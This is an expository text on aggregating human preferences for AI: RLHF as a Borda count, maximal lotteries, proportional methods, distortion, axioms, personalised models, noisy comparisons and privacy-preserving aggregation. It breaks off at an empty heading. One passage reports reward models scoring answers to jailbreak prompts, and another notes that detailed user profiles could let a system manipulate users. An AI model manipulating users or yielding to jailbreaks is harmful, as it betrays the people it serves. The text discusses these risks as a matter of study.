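Developers who tune language models usually know less about their respondents than a mediator running DiBS does, because they pool anonymous comparisons of answers to make one model for everybody. The standard method treats the respondents as one person who sometimes answers inconsistently. When people really disagree, this method can favour one option even though most of them prefer another.

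### From comparisons to a single score

The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three steps. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer uses their choices to train a reward model, a program that gives any answer a numerical score, or reward. The developer then adjusts the language model to write answers with higher rewards, while limiting how much it differs from the original.

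To get from choices to rewards, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. If answers a and b have rewards r(a) and r(b), the model assumes that a person picks a with probability

e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b))

The probability of choosing one option over another depends only on the gap between their rewards. It is 50% when the rewards are equal. The option with the higher reward has a 73% chance of being chosen when the gap is 1 and an 88% chance when the gap is 2. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the observed choices most likely.

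The formula doesn't include who made each choice. If a beats b in 60% of comparisons, the fitted gap is about 0.4 whether everyone slightly prefers a but sometimes picks b, or 60% of people always pick a and 40% always pick b. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as a respondent's identity or the instructions they received.

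### Why pooling amounts to a Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a reward model fitted in this way ranks options by their Borda count, which is the average rate at which an option beats each of the others in pairwise comparisons. Their theorem assumes that the developer has unlimited data, every pair of options is equally likely to appear, and the reward model can give each option any score. It also assumes a small penalty for large scores, which ensures exactly one best fit.

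If we ignore the penalty, a slight change to A's reward can't make the data more likely at the best fit, so the model's predicted average win rate for A must equal A's actual average win rate. The same is true of every other option. Since a higher reward always means a higher predicted average, the rewards rank the options by their actual average win rates.

Suppose 60% of annotators rank A over B over C, and 40% rank B over C over A. Then 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C, and everyone prefers B to C.

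| Option | Win rate against the other two | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 against B, 0.6 against C | 0.6 |
| B | 0.4 against A, 1.0 against C | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 against A, 0 against B | 0.2 |

Pooling therefore picks B, although 60% of annotators prefer A to B. The fitted reward for B is about 0.31 higher than for A and 1.55 higher than for C, so the model predicts that 58% of people will choose B over A, when only 40% do. It gets this pair wrong because it has only one score per option and has to match three win rates.

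If we remove C, A beats B by 60% to 40% and gets the higher reward. Everyone prefers B to C, but including C changes the winner. The Borda count therefore violates one of Arrow's conditions, that a group's ranking of two options should depend only on how individuals rank those two.

### Which pairs do people see?

In practice, some pairs appear more often than others. The fit gives more weight to the frequent pairs, so changing how often each pair appears can change the result even if everyone's preferences stay the same.

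In the example, A wins 60% of its comparisons against either B or C. B wins 40% of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, so its overall win rate depends on how often it is compared with each. If annotators compare A with B twice as often as they compare either one with C, B wins (2 × 0.4 + 1)/3 of its comparisons, which is also 60%, and the fitted rewards of A and B are equal. If they compare A with B three times as often, A's fitted reward is about 0.12 higher than B's.

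This could easily happen by accident. Suppose the developer draws both answers in each comparison at random from the current model's output, and the model writes A and B equally often. B gets the highest reward if C makes up more than 20% of the model's answers, and A does if C makes up less. The developer may never have thought of this as a decision about whose preferences should prevail.

### Is the Borda winner the better choice?

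Whether B is a good choice depends on how strongly people feel. If the 60% value A at 1, B at 0.9 and C at 0, and the 40% value B at 1, C at 0.5 and A at 0, then for every 100 people, B's total utility is 94 and A's is 60. But if the 60% value B at only 0.1, and the 40% value A at 0.8 and C at 0.9, A's total is 92 and B's is 46. The rankings are the same in both cases, so pooling picks B in both.

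Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that gives each option a single score can always rank options by average utility from such comparisons, however many it receives. The Borda count still has a rationale, since it treats the number of options a person ranks between two others as a sign of how strongly they prefer one to the other. Boutilier and colleagues show that this is the best possible guess on average if all utilities are drawn independently and uniformly from the same range. Siththaranjan and colleagues also find that the reward model ranks options correctly by average utility if people's deviations from the average follow the same distribution for every option, under mild conditions on that distribution.

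The guess goes wrong when one group has far more at stake on a particular option. In an example from their paper, a company trains a chatbot to help students apply to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which helps most users a little but badly harms the students who need the grant to afford college. Each student adds to the grant's Borda count the share of other options they like less, which can't exceed 1 however much they need the grant. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that letting a few people with extreme preferences dominate the result could be dangerous too, and the same cap prevents this.

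They also tested what happens when developers pool answers to different questions. In a public dataset of chatbot conversations, annotators chose the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful answer in the other half. The researchers trained reward models on each half and on the whole set, then tested them on pairs of answers to jailbreak prompts, which are designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer in 52% of cases, the one trained on harmlessness in 4%, and the one trained on the whole set in 25%.

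Their remedy is to estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score. A wide range suggests that people, or their instructions, disagree about the answer. On its own this didn't help, and the harmful answer got the higher average score slightly more often than before. But when the researchers penalised answers with a wide range, this rate fell from 25% to 20% in one version and 13% in another. The models' accuracy in judging helpfulness fell by only about two percentage points. Some disagreement can therefore be detected in pooled data even without labels, although a wide range doesn't show who disagrees or how much they care.

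### Maximal lotteries

A is the Condorcet winner in the example, meaning that a majority prefers it to each of the other options. A developer who thinks that such an option should always win needs a different rule, and also needs to decide what to do when there isn't one. Suppose the population consists of three groups:

- 40% rank A over B over C.
- 35% rank B over C over A.
- 25% rank C over A over B.

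Suppose 65% of people prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A, so each option loses to another. A maximal lottery handles such cycles by choosing an option at random, with probabilities that no other choice can beat on average. These probabilities are a best strategy in a game where two players each name an option, and a player's score is the share of people who prefer that player's option minus the share who prefer the opponent's.

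Here, the lottery picks A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%. If the opponent always picks A, the lottery loses by 0.3 when it picks B and wins by 0.2 when it picks C, so its average score is 0.2 × (−0.3) + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0. Its average score is also 0 against an opponent that always picks B or one that always picks C. B is the Borda winner in this population, with an average win rate of 0.55, even though the lottery picks it least often.

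Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) applies this idea to language models. The developer estimates how likely people are to prefer one answer to another, instead of fitting a reward, and trains the model to do well against the strongest possible opponent. The resulting model wins at least half of its comparisons with any other model, averaged over the population. Like RLHF, the method needs only pooled win rates.

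*Adaptive Preference Aggregation for Recommender Systems* (Heymann, 2025) describes an even simpler way to reach a maximal lottery, found by Florian Brandl and Felix Brandt. An urn contains several balls for each option. The mediator draws two balls, asks a randomly chosen voter which of the two options is better, and replaces the losing ball with another ball for the winner. Occasionally the mediator replaces a ball with one for a random option, so no option disappears for good. Under some technical conditions, the proportions in the urn approach the maximal lottery. The mediator doesn't have to store any votes, because it needs only the current contents of the urn.

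If the urn starts with equal numbers of A, B and C in the 60-40 example, B grows twice as fast as A at first because it wins every comparison with C. But this removes C from the urn, so more and more of B's comparisons are with A. Once there are more than five times as many balls for A as for C, B starts to shrink, and eventually almost every ball is for A. The urn reaches a different answer from RLHF because the pairs voters see change as the urn's contents change.

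Heymann adapts the process to systems that recommend different things to different users by replacing the urn with a neural network. The network takes in what the system knows about a user and outputs the number of balls for each option, and each comparison adjusts the network slightly. In a small simulation with two distinguishable groups of voters, the network learned the correct lottery for each group. Heymann presents this as a toy example, and the method has not been tested at the scale of a real recommender system.

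### Answers in proportion to the population

Maximal lotteries can still ignore a large minority. With two options and a 51-49 split, both RLHF and NLHF always choose the first. If two people in a hundred move from the first option to the second, both methods switch completely to the second. In *Population-Proportional Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) want a model to give each answer roughly in proportion to the number of people who like it best.

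With full rankings, the mediator could pick a person at random and use their favourite. Pooled comparisons don't always reveal how many people have each favourite. If half a population ranks A over B over C and the other half ranks C over B over A, every pair is tied. Every pair is also tied if half rank B over A over C and half rank C over A over B, but then B is the favourite of half the population and A is nobody's favourite.

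Kim and colleagues instead calculate the largest share of people who could have each option as their favourite. Everyone whose favourite is A prefers it to every alternative, so this share can't be larger than A's worst win rate. The method chooses each option with probability proportional to its worst win rate. In the 60-40 example, the worst win rates are 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0 for C, so it picks A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time, which matches the population. It also recovers the right shares in the example with a cycle.

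| Method | 60-40 example | Example with a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF (Borda count) | B | B |
| NLHF (maximal lottery) | A | A 50%, B 20%, C 30% |
| Population-proportional | A 60%, B 40% | A 40%, B 35%, C 25% |

When the worst win rates add up to more than 1, the match is imperfect. If three options all tie with each other, their worst win rates add up to 1.5 and the method picks each option a third of the time. An option that half the population likes best would then get only two thirds of its fair share. In general, every option gets at least its fair share divided by the sum of the worst win rates. The developer can calculate this sum from the pooled data, so they know how far off the result could be.

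No method can guarantee every group some representation and also always choose a Condorcet winner. Kim and colleagues therefore add a setting that gradually shifts their method from proportional choice to choosing the option with the best worst-case win rate. They tested it on 100,000 comparisons sampled from 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The strictly proportional version beat a random recommendation in 60% of comparisons, while RLHF and NLHF each did so in 78%. However, the proportional version gave even the worst-represented film 49% of its fair share, while RLHF and NLHF never recommended some people's favourites. At the other end of the setting, the method also beat a random recommendation in 78% of comparisons, but it left out some favourites too.

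The results for language models are less clear. The researchers tuned a small model, Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, on comparisons that another language model generated to represent two groups of evaluators. They compared their method with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that tunes a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. When the groups differed in expertise, the worst-represented group got 54% of its fair share under the proportional version and 52% under DPO. When the groups preferred different styles, it got 75% under the proportional version and 80% under DPO.

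Proportional choice may also not be what users want. In the 60-40 example, always answering A gives 60% of people their favourite. Choosing A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time gives, on average, only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%, of people their favourite. The minority gains because it sometimes gets its favourite, but the majority loses more in total.

### How much welfare can pooling lose?

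With ordinary rankings, distortion (the worst-case loss of welfare) grows with the number of options. Gölz and colleagues find that distortion doesn't have to grow this way for language models, because the noise in people's choices reveals something about how strong their preferences are.

They assume that each user's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that each user follows their own Bradley-Terry model. Someone whose preferred answer is better by d picks it with probability

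1 / (1 + e^(−βd))

where β measures how decisive people are. If β is 5, someone with a gap of 1 picks their preferred answer 99% of the time, while someone with a gap of 0.1 does so only 62% of the time. People who hardly care therefore often cancel each other out, and those who care a lot have more influence on the total.

This only partly corrects for differences in stakes. Suppose 19 out of 100 users value A at 1 and B at 0, while the other 81 value B at 0.1 and A at 0. With β at 5, B wins 50.5% of comparisons. But A has a total utility of 19 and B has only 8.1, so choosing B loses more than half the available welfare. If we make the second group larger and its stakes smaller while keeping the vote almost tied, the ratio approaches

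(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This ratio is about 1.1 when β is 1, 2.5 when β is 5, and 5 when β is 10. It grows with β because more decisive people answer the same way whether they care a little or a lot. If the probability of picking an answer rose linearly with the utility gap, pooled shares would show which answer had the higher average utility, and this loss would disappear.

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user contributes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion lower than roughly β/2 for large β. NLHF reaches this limit. RLHF's worst-case distortion is at least roughly β and at most proportional to β². The difference is much larger when the tuned model has to stay close to the original, as it does in practice. NLHF keeps the same guarantee relative to the best model within the permitted distance, but RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β, and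 it can be arbitrarily large if the developer doesn't draw the two answers in each pair independently. Under this constraint, RLHF has to trade answers off against one another, so the sizes of the fitted rewards matter as well as their order, and those sizes may be a poor guide to average utility.

Part of this loss arises because the comparisons are anonymous. If a developer had many comparisons from each user and knew who made each one, they could estimate every user's utilities in this model and choose the best answer.

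Other rules that use pairwise comparisons also do fairly well. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) shows that Copeland's rule, which picks the option that beats the most others by majority vote, has at most twice the distortion of the best possible method, regardless of the number of options. In the same setting, rules that rely mainly on people's first choices can do much worse as the number of options or β grows.

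These are worst cases, and typical losses may be much smaller. In simulations and on a real dataset, Boutilier and colleagues found that simple rules, including the Borda count, lost very little welfare on average. Halpern and colleagues cite a 2026 paper revisiting the distortion results, whose title describes RLHF as "a decent utilitarian aligner". Even when distortion is low for the whole population, a small group can fare poorly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) therefore examines whether one model can give many overlapping groups the best possible guarantee at once, without needing much more data or computation.

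### When everyone agrees and the model doesn't

Measuring distortion requires assumptions about utilities. Another way to judge a method is to check whether it satisfies axioms, the social choice term for basic conditions that most people would accept. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) check two in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*. Pareto optimality requires the reward model to rank a above b if everyone does. Pairwise majority consistency requires the reward model to produce the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists.

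The 60-40 example violates the second axiom because the fitted rewards rank B first, even though majorities prefer A to B, A to C and B to C. The Borda count satisfies the first axiom because, if everyone prefers a to b, then a does at least as well as b against every other option and wins their direct comparison.

Ge and colleagues show that both axioms can fail when the reward model can't score each option independently of the others. They study linear reward models, which describe each answer by a list of features and score it by adding these up with fixed weights. This simplifies a common design, in which a language model turns an answer into a list of numbers and a final layer combines them into a reward. They find that every standard way of fitting a linear reward model, including Bradley-Terry, violates both axioms for some populations, even if every voter's preferences fit a linear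 model and the developer has everyone's full ranking.

The proof uses three answers that differ a lot and a near-copy of each. One answer, c, has a copy, c′, that all voters prefer to it. Compared with c, c′ has slightly less of the first feature and more of the second, by an even smaller amount. Voters disagree about the large differences between the three main answers, and the weights that best fit those disagreements give the first feature a positive weight and limit the weight of the second, so c gets a higher reward than c′. Different weights would fix this mistake but fit the large disagreements less well, so the best fit leaves a small error on a pair about which everyone agrees.

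Fitting the model to majority opinions instead of individual ones satisfies majority consistency, but Ge and colleagues prove that any linear rule that uses only the direction of each majority must violate Pareto optimality for some population. They then construct a rule that satisfies both axioms. It gives each answer a point for every other answer it beats by majority vote. Among the answers that some choice of weights can put first without reversing a unanimous preference, it puts the one with the most points first. It then fills each remaining place in the same way. The rule needs to know only which answer in each pair the majority prefers and whether that preference is unanimous, so it works with pooled comparisons.

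The paper describes its results as theoretical and doesn't claim that the new rule outperforms RLHF. In practice, a developer sees only a sample of people's preferences and so can't be certain that any preference is unanimous. Large reward models are more flexible than linear ones with fixed features, which probably brings them closer to the case where the Borda result holds. If so, they would respect unanimous preferences but could still overrule majorities.

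### One model or many?

All these methods assume the group needs a single model, even if it sometimes answers at random. But if one user prefers short answers and another prefers long ones, they may not need to compromise.

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* that picking one winner often discards answers that people would accept. They asked 20 Malaysian participants to judge three answers to each of 107 prompts, with three participants per prompt, and let them accept as many answers as they liked. For 79% of prompts, at least two answers had majority support. One of their examples is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

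The 79% figure is weaker evidence of different cultural perspectives than it may seem. Participants accepted 65% of all answers. If they had accepted each answer at random with that probability, about 80% of prompts would have had at least two answers with majority support. The study does show that choosing a single winner can hide how acceptable the other answers are, and participants' written reasons suggest that at least some of the discarded answers reflected a coherent local point of view.

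A model could also offer several answers and let each user choose. In the 60-40 example, showing both A and B gives everyone their favourite. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, measure the probability that a random user likes at least one of k answers as much as whatever a competing model offers. They prove that suitable training can guarantee a probability of k/(k + 1) and that no method can guarantee more. The guaranteed probability is 50% for one answer, 67% for two and 90% for nine.

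Sampling several answers from a model trained with NLHF may satisfy no more users than sampling one. If 51% of users prefer one answer, the model always gives that answer, and nine copies still satisfy only 51%. Cai and Zheng therefore train the model in a game with k + 1 players, in which each player tries to beat the best of the others' answers. This rewards a player for covering preferences that the others miss.

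Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that developers should stop optimising for an average user who may not exist. If 60% of annotators like direct answers and 40% like careful qualifications, a single model will suit the second group badly, while personal models could suit both. She cites improvements of 15% to 30% over impersonal models on LaMP, a benchmark for personalised text. Personalisation may be practical for many users, since a system can store a small set of adjustments for each user instead of a whole model, and one existing system serves thousands of such sets on a single graphics processor.

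Personal models require the developer to learn about individuals, which pooling largely avoids. Gârbacea acknowledges that a detailed profile could help a system manipulate its user or show them only views they already hold. She argues these risks are manageable if users can inspect, correct and delete their profiles.

A further objection is that people need common standards. If every user has a different model, regulators will find it harder to check how the models behave, and a model that does whatever its user likes may harm somebody else. Gârbacea agrees that some behaviour must be the same for everyone, including factual accuracy and protections for third parties, but she would let users choose the tone, length and technical level of answers. She would allow personalisation on politically or morally sensitive topics only with safeguards.

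Giving each person their own model, much as a Fisher market gives each buyer a separate bundle, removes the need to combine preferences about tone. A developer still has to combine preferences about whether a model should help with a request that could harm others. People also disagree about which behaviour can be personalised and which needs a shared rule. Gârbacea suggests settling this through open deliberation and decisions that people can challenge, so a developer would still need some way to combine their views.

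## How precise must the responses be, and what does privacy cost?

Most of the guarantees so far assume that agents answer accurately. In practice, people misread questions, guess when two options look alike, or blur their answers to protect their privacy. A procedure can tolerate many of these errors only if they cancel out.

### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Suppose three agents with ideal points of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 send the mediator directions weighted by distance, as in DiBS. If their answers are accurate, they add up to 1.4 − 3x and bring the proposal to the mean, 0.467. Now suppose each answer is off by a random amount, as often too high as too low, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical error) of 0.1. If the step size in round t is 1/(3t), the proposal after t rounds is the average of t noisy estimates of the mean. It is typically off by 0.058 after one round and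 0.0058 after a hundred. With a fixed step size of 0.1, the proposal would keep fluctuating by about 0.024 however long the process ran.

Adding agents has the same effect as adding rounds, because the average of 10,000 independent random errors is typically a hundredth the size of a single error.

If every agent instead answers 0.1 too high in every round, the sum becomes 1.7 − 3x and the proposal settles at 0.567. This error is systematic, so more rounds only bring the proposal closer to the wrong number, and adding agents with the same bias doesn't help. The default slider positions in Garg and colleagues' budget experiment may have caused an error of this kind. Uneven participation also causes systematic error. If 60% of a population supports a plan and supporters are twice as likely to respond as opponents, a poll will show about 75% support, whether it collects 400 answers or 400,000.

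Random mistakes can also shift the outcome if some agents make more of them than others. Suppose the mediator asks randomly drawn agents only whether the number should be lower or higher, and moves it a small fixed distance each time. With accurate answers, the number settles around the median, 0.3. But people tend to hesitate when a proposal is already close to what they want. If the chance of answering "higher" follows the Bradley-Terry formula, with the gap set to five times the distance to the agent's ideal point, the number settles at about 0.43. There, the agents at 0.2 and 0.3 answer wrongly 24% and 34% of the time, and the agent at 0.9 only 9% of the time, so the one agent who wants a higher number offsets the two who want a lower one. This shift is an error if the goal was the median, but it may be an improvement if hesitation is a sign that an agent has little at stake.

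### How many answers pin down a share?

When a mediator estimates a share from a random sample, the standard error measures how far the estimate typically is from the true share. If the true share is p and the sample contains n answers, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of a sample share is largest when the true share p is one half, where it equals 0.5/√n for n answers. With 400 answers, it is at most 2.5 percentage points, and about 95% of samples of this size give a share within 5 points of the true share. The size of the population hardly matters as long as it is much larger than the sample. Halving the error takes four times as many answers, or 1,600.

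Four hundred answers are plenty to establish that a 60% majority exists, since 60% is four standard errors above one half. The mediator would need about 40,000 answers to detect a 51% majority with the same confidence.

Pooled comparisons need more answers because each pair of options has its own share to estimate. Twenty films form 190 pairs, so the 100,000 comparisons in Kim and colleagues' test would provide about 526 per pair if spread evenly, giving a standard error of at most 2.2 percentage points. A hundred films form 4,950 pairs, and 400 answers for each would total almost two million. A reward model can be fitted with fewer answers because it has only one score per option, but this assumes that the scores explain every pair.

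### Finding a direction with yes-or-no questions

A direction is harder to estimate than a share because it consists of several numbers. The usual method is to propose a small random change to the current proposal and ask the agent whether it would be an improvement. If the agent says yes, the mediator records the change. If the agent says no, the mediator records its opposite. The sum of the recorded changes is the estimate:

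y₁u₁ + y₂u₂ + … + yₘuₘ

where uₖ is the k-th random change and yₖ is +1 for yes and −1 for no. This formula comes from *Sign-OPT* (Cheng, Singh and colleagues, 2019), whose subject is fooling image classifiers, but it works for any source of comparisons.

Suppose an agent would most like to increase road spending by 0.8 for every 0.6 it adds to the park.

| Random change (road, park) | Answer | Recorded change |
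|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.4) | Yes | (0.9, 0.4) |
| (−0.5, 0.9) | Yes | (−0.5, 0.9) |
| (0.3, −1.0) | No | (−0.3, 1.0) |
| (−1.0, −0.1) | No | (1.0, 0.1) |

The sum is (1.1, 2.4), which correctly points toward more of both but is about 29 degrees off the agent's preferred direction. The estimate improves with more questions because every recorded change points at least slightly in that direction, while the sideways parts point left as often as right and gradually cancel.

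Suppose the mediator draws each number in a random change from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each answer then adds about 0.8 on average along the preferred direction, so m answers add about 0.8m. If the proposal has n numbers, the random contributions in each of the n − 1 sideways directions typically add up to about √m, for a combined length of about √(m(n − 1)). The sideways error is therefore about 1.25 × √((n − 1)/m) times as large as the useful part, which gives these typical angles between the estimate and the true direction.

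| Questions | 5 budget items | 50 budget items |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 38° | 70° |
| 100 | 14° | 41° |
| 1,000 | 5° | 16° |
| 10,000 | 1° | 5° |

Ten times as many items require roughly ten times as many questions. In *Gradient Testing and Estimation by Comparisons*, Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) design a method that finds a direction in n dimensions to within an error of ε using a number of questions proportional to n log(1/ε), and prove that no method can achieve a better rate. Intuitively, a yes-or-no answer can at best halve the set of remaining directions, while every extra dimension multiplies the number of directions the mediator has to tell apart.

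Their method still has an advantage over adding up random changes. To halve the error, their method needs an additional number of questions proportional to n, whereas adding up random changes needs four times as many questions as before. But the result assumes that the agent never answers wrongly.

Checking a direction can take fewer questions than finding one. A mediator might suspect that an agent still wants to move in the same direction as in the last round. Tao and colleagues show that the number of questions needed to test such a guess doesn't depend on the dimension, if the mediator chooses them at random and accepts being wrong up to a third of the time. But the number is large. Their algorithm asks 3,516 questions, whether the proposal contains 50 numbers or a million.

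### Small changes are hard to judge

The size of the test changes matters too. Suppose an agent with an ideal point of 0.3 and a squared-distance loss is considering a proposal of 0.25. If the mediator asks about adding 0.2, the agent says no, because 0.45 is further from 0.3 than 0.25 is. The mediator would wrongly conclude that the agent wants a lower number. Asking again would not correct this error, because the agent would give the same answer.

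Tao and colleagues show that if the slope of the agent's cost changes by at most L per unit of distance, a test change of length r can misjudge the direction only when the slope along it is smaller than Lr/2. In the example, L is 2 and r is 0.2, so the answer is reliable only for slopes steeper than 0.2, and the slope at 0.25 is only 0.1. Test changes therefore have to get smaller as an agent approaches its ideal point.

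However, people find it hard to choose between two nearly identical proposals. *A One-bit, Comparison-Based Gradient Estimator* (Cai, McKenzie and colleagues, 2020) studies comparisons by people who sometimes answer wrongly. One example is adjusting a powered leg brace by asking the user which of two settings feels more comfortable. The paper's guarantee assumes that an agent answers correctly with some fixed probability p above one half, and the number of questions grows in proportion to 1/(p − ½)². An agent who is right 60% of the time must therefore answer 16 times as many questions as one who is right 90% of the time.

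The guarantee doesn't cover agents whose answers approach coin flips as the two proposals become more alike, though people probably behave more like these agents. For them, the growth with dimension can be much worse than linear. A mediator therefore has to compromise between large changes, which can mislead, and small ones, which produce noisy answers.

The mediator can ask far fewer questions if each agent cares mainly about a few items. Cai and colleagues consider only directions concentrated on about s of the d items and choose the one that best fits the answers. The number of questions then grows with s log(2d/s). For 1,000 items, this factor is about 30 if only five matter and 693 if they all do. The mediator doesn't need to know in advance which five matter.

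### Ten investors and a shared fund

Gupta and colleagues tested how well DiBS works when the mediator has to estimate directions this way. In their simulation, ten investors share a fund, and the mediator decides what fraction of it to put into each of 5, 10, 20 or 50 stocks. Each investor wants to minimize a measure of the portfolio's risk minus a multiple of its expected return. For each investor, the researchers estimated the stocks' risks and returns from real share prices over a randomly chosen period, from five days to eight years, and set a random appetite for risk. The investors therefore disagreed about both what they wanted and what the stocks were likely to do.

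For each number of stocks, the researchers generated 100 scenarios. In each, they ran DiBS with exact directions, and again with directions estimated from 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 comparisons per investor at every step. They measured the distance between the two final portfolios and divided it by the distance between the starting portfolio and the one reached with exact directions. A relative error of 0 means the comparisons led to the same portfolio as exact directions, and an error of 1 means they led to a portfolio as far from it as the starting point was.

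The error fell as the number of comparisons rose, and larger sets of stocks needed more comparisons to reach the same accuracy. Even with far fewer comparisons than stocks, the median relative error stayed below 1. The trends were similar for groups of two, three and five investors.

An error below 1 means only that the mediator ended up closer to the right portfolio than it began, but it is notable that such poor estimates helped at all. With 50 stocks, a direction based on one comparison is usually almost at right angles to the true one. On average, though, about 11% of its length lies along the true direction. Over many steps and across investors, the sideways errors can cancel while the proposal slowly moves towards the right portfolio. This would explain the result, and it suggests that a mediator can partly make up for poor estimates by taking more steps.

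The simulation ran for up to 1,000 steps, so an investor could face 1,000 questions at one comparison per step, or ten million at 10,000 comparisons per step. Finding the ideal portfolios for the distance weights could take more. These are a lot of questions for a person to answer. The simulated investors also answered from a formula, so the experiment shows what happens when answers are scarce, but not when people make mistakes.

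### What a total gives away

Two totals can reveal an individual answer, even though adding up answers seems to protect the agents who gave them. Suppose only the agents at 0.2 and 0.3 take part at first. At x = 0.5, their weighted directions add up to −0.5. When the third agent joins, the total at the same proposal becomes −0.1. The difference, +0.4, is the new agent's answer, so anyone who saw both totals can infer that its ideal point is 0.9. The subtraction would work just as well with a thousand earlier participants.

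Totals from several rounds can reveal more than any single total, even if the group stays the same. If the mediator asks how many agents want a higher number, the answer is three at 0.1, two at 0.25, one at 0.5 and none at 0.95. These counts show that one ideal point lies between 0.1 and 0.25, one between 0.25 and 0.5, and one between 0.5 and 0.95. Further counts would narrow the ranges. The mediator still doesn't know which agent has which ideal point, but somebody who already knows two agents' ideal points can work out the third.

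### Adding up answers without seeing them

Masks that cancel in the sum, as in secure aggregation, can at least hide the answers from whoever computes the total. To create these masks, each pair of agents can agree on a secret random number, which one adds to its answer and the other subtracts from its own. The following example uses the three agents' answers at x = 0.5, counted in tenths, and keeps only the last two digits of each result.

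| Ideal point | Answer | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −3 | +61, +27 | 85 |
| 0.3 | −2 | −61, +30 | 67 |
| 0.9 | +4 | −27, −30 | 47 |

The mediator adds 85, 67 and 47 to get 199 and keeps the last two digits, 99. In this arithmetic, 99 stands for −1, just as an odometer turned back by one from 00 shows 99. The total is therefore −0.1, which is correct.

The masks don't prevent the before-and-after comparison when somebody joins, and the first two agents could still pool their answers and subtract them from the total to find the third's.

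A group can also combine masks with encryption to compute an average without a central mediator. In *Faithful and Privacy-Preserving Implementation of Average Consensus* (Teranishi, Kogiso and Tanaka, 2025), each agent starts with a number and repeatedly moves it towards those of its neighbours in a network, until everyone holds the average. A supervisor hands out encrypted masks beforehand. These cancel when an agent adds up the messages it receives, so the agent learns only a weighted sum of its neighbours' numbers. The method also includes payments meant to make honest reports worthwhile.

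The protection requires a supervisor that colludes with no one, because the supervisor knows every mask. An agent that hears from only one neighbour can work out that neighbour's number from the sum, and the guarantee covers only coalitions with fewer members than the smallest number of neighbours any agent hears from. In the paper's simulation with five agents, some hear from only two others, so the guarantee covers a single curious agent but not two working together. The proof also treats the whole sequence of an agent's own numbers as information it is allowed to have. Over the simulation's 30 rounds, an agent that knew the weights in the network might be able to use this sequence to work out the others' starting numbers.

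### Negotiating in secret

More powerful techniques can hide the proposals as well as the answers. *Scalability Evaluation of Secure Computations for Multi-Issue Negotiation* (Sakuma, Okuhara and Kawachi, 2025) studies agents who must agree on a set of items, each of which uses up part of a shared capacity. Every agent has a private value for each item, and the aim is to find the set with the highest total value that stays within the capacity. The mediator searches by hill climbing, which starts with a random set, adds or removes one item at a time, and keeps each change that raises the total value. A variant called simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse set so that it doesn't get stuck.

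An earlier protocol by Katsuhide Fujita, Takayuki Ito and Mark Klein hides the agents' individual values but shows every proposal and its total value. If adding a library raises the total from 30 to 37, everyone learns that the group values the library at 7. With only two agents, one who values it at 2 can then infer that the other values it at 5.

Sakuma and colleagues therefore reveal only the final agreement and its total value. Each agent splits each of its values into two random shares and sends one to each of two separate servers. For example, suppose the agents want to add 7 and 5, using arithmetic that wraps around to 0 at 13. They could split 7 into 9 and 11, and 5 into 4 and 1. The first server adds 9 and 4 to get 0, and the second adds 11 and 1 to get 12. These results add up to 12, the correct total, but neither server's shares reveal anything about 7 or 5. Adding shares is easy,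 but comparing two hidden totals or drawing a hidden random number requires the servers to exchange much more data.

The researchers ran both protocols with 2 to 17 agents and up to 100 changes per negotiation. They found the following costs with 17 agents.

| | Proposals and totals visible | Only the final result visible |
|---|---|---|
| Time, simulated annealing | 677 seconds | 10,659 seconds |
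| Data, simulated annealing | 71 GB | 2.3 TB |
| Data, hill climbing | 81 GB | 1.7 TB |

Hiding the intermediate steps made simulated annealing about 16 times slower, at almost three hours, and increased the data exchanged about thirtyfold. All the parties were programs on one laptop, but sending 2.3 terabytes over a single one-gigabit-per-second link would take another five hours, even without delays.

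Sakuma and colleagues estimate that running time grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. In their breakdown of the simulated annealing runs, however, the measured steps took 500 seconds with 8 agents and 7,527 seconds with 16, a fifteenfold increase rather than the fourfold one their estimate implies. Drawing hidden random numbers accounted for 70% of the time with 16 agents, so a better method for that step could shorten the runs considerably. Without one, it is hard to predict the running time for 30 agents, let alone 1,000.

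Privacy may also make the search worse. Ordinary simulated annealing is less likely to accept a change the more value it would lose. Calculating that probability on hidden numbers takes a lot of computation, so the researchers use a fixed chance of acceptance at each stage of the search, which treats small and large losses alike. They say that the quality of agreements held up, but the measures they list for the experiment are time, data and rounds of computation.

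The protocol assumes that all the mediators follow the rules and that the two holding the shares never cooperate, because together they could recover every agent's values. Agents must also state their values as numbers on a common scale, because the procedure maximises a sum. Secure computation can therefore help agents who know their utilities and want to keep them private, but it doesn't remove the other obstacles to using utilities.

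### Limiting what the result reveals

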